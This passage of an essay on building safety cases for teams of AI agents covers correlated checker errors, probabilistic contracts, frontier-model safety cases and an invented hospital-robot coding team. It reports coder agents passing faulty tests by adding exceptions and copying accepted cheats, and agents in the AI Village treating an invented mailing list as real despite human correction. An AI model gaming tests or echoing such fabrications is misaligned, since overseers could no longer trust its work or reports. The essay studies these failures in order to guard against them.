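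| None | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 10% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the checkers share a blind spot covering even 1% of errors, the proportion that they all miss is about eleven times higher than the independent calculation gives, and adding more checkers cannot reduce it below 1%. Testers who measure each checker separately cannot tell the rows apart, because the middle column is the same in all of them. They have to give all the checkers the same errors and count those that every checker misses.

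In *The Six Sigma Agent*, a commercial proposal, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) have several agents perform the same small task and vote on the result. They calculate an error rate of 0.11% for five agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, and aim for 3.4 errors per million with more agents. The basic calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. They use different models to encourage this, and also analyse correlated errors. If all five agents were wrong together on 1% of tasks, the error rate would be about 1.1%. To achieve 3.4 errors per million, the rate of shared errors would also have to be below 3.4 per million, which would take almost 900,000 error-free trials to demonstrate.

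Evidence about current models makes independence doubtful. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that supervising agents can therefore inherit the biases of the agents they monitor, but their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

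However, agents that run on the same model do not always have the same blind spots. The reviewer in Vaid's experiment ran on the same model as the workers and still rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Judging code is a different task from writing it under pressure to pass a test. For this kind of cheat, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.7%, at 95% confidence.

Using different models does not guarantee that agents will judge independently, because they can influence one another. Reid and colleagues describe a case in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and files. One agent invented a mailing list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. Agents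 that check a claim should therefore give their answers before they see anyone else's.

### Controls and checks on controls

The 2026 Gradient Institute report separates controls, which prevent failures or limit the damage, from assurance activities, which test whether the controls work. For example, requiring a person to approve each payment before an agent sends it is a control. Secretly adding ten known bad payments to that person's queue and counting how many they approve is an assurance activity.

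The distinction matters because teams often treat having a control as evidence that it works. A record that a reviewer approved every change shows only that the reviewer was present. If agents produce hundreds of requests a day, the reviewer may approve them by reflex, and the record would look the same. A safety case needs the result of the second test, measured at the workload the reviewer will face.

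In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend testing a team in stages. Testers begin in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software environment, with few agents and a narrow range of permitted actions. They add agents, actions and realistic conditions as their confidence in the controls increases, and gradually raise the possible impact of a failure. They also make a sub-agent unavailable, delay a reply or corrupt an intermediate result, then check whether the team contains the fault or spreads it. They combine simulations with data from real use, comparisons with a baseline and deliberate attacks. Reid and colleagues also recommend checking whether each measurement predicts the outcomes people care about. For instance, a test that counts how often agents agree may be measuring false consensus.

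How much of the team an organisation can test depends on who governs the agents. The 2026 report distinguishes three tiers:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | What the organisation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | Test, change or stop the whole team |
| Federated | Several organisations follow shared rules | Test its own agents, and the others only as far as the rules allow |
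| Open | No central authority | Limit what its own agents can do and verify what others tell them |

The tractor and baler from different makers are close to the federated tier, since each maker relies on a promise about the other's machine. A company can also change tier without noticing, for example when a customer sends an agent to a team built to serve human customers. The team then interacts with an agent the company has never tested. The company's safety case should therefore state which outside parties it assumes are human.

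### Contracts with probabilities

Assume-guarantee contracts let engineers combine claims about separate machines, but engineers can rarely guarantee anything about a language model with certainty. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose contracts that hold with a stated probability. They divide the checks on an agent into three layers according to when the necessary information becomes available.

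In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the patients and bring water if needed. Before the robot moves, the user layer checks that the plan follows the instruction and the rules, such as not disturbing patients during rest periods. The operational layer then uses sensor data to check whether the robot may act under current conditions, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. The functional layer monitors the robot's movements as they happen. Each layer's guarantee serves as an assumption for the layer after it.

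Let U, O and F be the events that the three guarantees hold. The chain rule of probability gives

P(U and O and F) = P(U) × P(O, given U) × P(F, given U and O).

If all three factors are 0.99, the plan is safe in all three respects with probability 0.970. This formula does not assume independence, but testers must measure the second factor on plans that passed the first layer correctly, and the third on plans for which both earlier guarantees held.

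If testers have measured each layer separately, they can use a weaker bound:

P(U and O and F) ≥ P(U) + P(O) + P(F) − 2.

With 0.99 for each layer, this gives at least 0.97. With 0.9, it gives at least 0.7, whereas multiplying the three figures gives 0.729, which could be too high if the failures are not independent. With 0.6, the bound is below zero and therefore uninformative. Correlated failures are less of a problem here than with the three checkers, because the plan is safe only if every layer's guarantee holds. If the layers all fail on the same plans, fewer plans fail in total. With redundant checkers, an error gets through only if they all miss it, so the most errors get through when the checkers miss the same ones.

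The bounds also apply to only one plan. If plans were independent and each had a 0.97 chance of being safe, a robot that completed 50 a day would get through the day without a violation only 22% of the time. Demonstrating a bound of 0.99 for a single layer takes about 300 independent runs without a failure, and runs of the same task are not fully independent. The figures hold only while the tasks and the model stay similar to those in the tests. Bensalem and colleagues list dependent data and changing conditions as open problems.

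Their argument that the checks need information from three different times is convincing for a physical robot, but it does not require three separate programs, since they accept that a single component could contain the three stages. A team of agents presents a larger difficulty, which they call "the most important unfinished business" in this field. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, give a customer-service example in which several agents each issue a customer a credit within their own limits, but the total exceeds the company's cap. Every agent's contract could hold with probability 1 and the company would still break its rule. Preventing this requires a contract for the total and a program with access to all the credits, much as the reconnaissance drones needed a monitor for the whole mission.

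### Safety cases for frontier models

The models in these teams increasingly have their own safety arguments. Companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have included safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) contend in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that this work has borrowed the term "safety case" from safety engineering but left out much of the method.

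Feakins and colleagues object mainly to the timing of many frontier safety cases, in which developers argue after training that a model is safe to release because tests did not reveal a dangerous ability. In aviation, engineers make an engine safe through decisions that reduce risk throughout its development, and the tests before release are only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start with hazards, record how choices about training affect them, and maintain the case until they retire the model. They also criticise one published argument for giving no reasoning to connect its evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks.

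Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, thinks safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing them. They also discuss Bowen and colleagues, who worry that developers could stop testing once they had one persuasive argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers know these dangers as "paper safety", and that developers collect evidence for a proper safety case throughout a system's life.

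The reply is right about how people should write safety cases, but it does not show that a company rushing to release a model would write one that way. Greenblatt's concern is therefore a good reason to have outsiders review the case and test its claims themselves. The comparison with aviation is also limited, because engineers choose the shape of an engine part, whereas developers influence a model's behaviour indirectly through training. Developers can record why they chose certain training data, but they usually cannot trace a particular safe behaviour to that choice, so testing will have to support more of the argument than it does for an engine.

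A safety case for a model is also only part of the safety case a team needs. Vaid's agents ran on released models with fixed settings, and a model that seldom cheated when working alone cheated in most cases once the shared record contained an accepted cheat. Whoever builds the team has to make a separate argument about the record, the tools and the other agents.

### A coding team for the hospital robot

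Suppose the makers of the hospital robot assign work on its software to a team of five agents, all running on the same model: an orchestrator, three coders and a reviewer. The team must make the robot slow to half a metre per second when its floor sensor detects water. One test, copied from an older version, still requires one metre per second in Ward 7, even on a wet floor. Correct code will fail this test. A coder could pass it by adding an exception for Ward 7, but the robot would then be unable to stop in time for a person walking towards it on a wet floor there.

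The analysts identify two hazards. The team may accept such an exception, and other coders may copy it. The analysts also set a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property requires that no accepted change lets the robot exceed the limit for its floor. The liveness property requires that every task ends within two hours, with either working code or a report explaining why there is none.

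The designers prevent coders from editing the tests, and they write a second, hidden set. They label code as accepted only after it passes the hidden tests, as Vaid recommends. They also switch the reviewer to a different model.

In this invented example, the testers plant faulty tests in 30 tasks and run each task ten times in a sandbox. The hidden tests detect cheating in 45 runs, but in 12 of those runs another coder copies the rejected code. The analysts add rejected code to the list of hazards, and the designers delete it from the shared record. Vaid suggests deleting rejected code but has not tested whether this works, so the testers repeat all 300 runs.

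Copying stops, but 40 runs now take more than two hours because coders keep retrying failed approaches. Cemri and colleagues often found this kind of repetition. The designers therefore keep a short reason for each rejection in the record, without the code. In the third round, the team accepts no cheats and finishes all but six runs in time.

If the 300 runs were independent, they would support a claim that the team accepts a cheat in fewer than 1% of runs. If the outcome depends entirely on the task, the testers have only 30 independent results, which support a claim of fewer than about 10%. Thirty new tasks would therefore be more informative than another 300 runs of the same tasks. The robot's own safety case also relied on an inspection of the code that limits its speed. The agents have changed that code, so somebody has to repeat the inspection.

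Ma and colleagues have automated a similar loop. One agent examines the record of a simulated workflow, finds where a failure arose and points to the steps that prove it. A second agent changes the workflow's controls, and a third reviews the change. The simulation then runs again to check that the failure has gone and the team still completes its task. The models and the task stay fixed during the repair, so any improvement should come from the new controls. However, language models do the diagnosis, the repair and the review, so they may all overlook the same problem.

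### Changing the model

Suppose a better model becomes available, and the makers want to use it for the orchestrator and the coders. Some of the evidence would remain valid, but most of the measurements of the agents' behaviour would not:

| Evidence in the safety case | After the change |
|---|---|
| Coders cannot edit the tests | Still valid if ordinary software enforces it, but testers should check that the new model finds no way round |
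| The hidden tests match the requirement | Still valid |
| How often coders cheat or copy a cheat | Invalid |
| How many bad changes the reviewer catches | Invalid, because the reviewer will see different mistakes |
| How far the coders' and reviewer's blind spots overlap | Invalid |
| How many tasks finish within two hours | Invalid |
| Braking trials on hospital floors | Still valid |

Reid and colleagues advised in 2025 that any agent whose software is updated needs new tests. This is not enough in the fourth row, where the reviewer's evidence no longer applies even though its model has not changed. The makers should retest the whole team.

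A model with a good reputation still needs these tests. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat in Vaid's experiments, but Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The results may depend on the version, the task or the team's setup. A more capable model could also find exceptions that the hidden tests do not cover, so the analysts have to review the hazards as well as repeat the old tests.

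Replacing the agents one at a time would limit the damage from a bad model, but it would create untested combinations. Changing the orchestrator and three coders in sequence produces three mixed teams before the final one. It would be simpler to run the complete new team in a sandbox on the same tasks as the old team, while the old team continues to do the real work. If a supplier can change the model without notice, the makers also need a contract that fixes the version, or they may not know that their evidence no longer applies.
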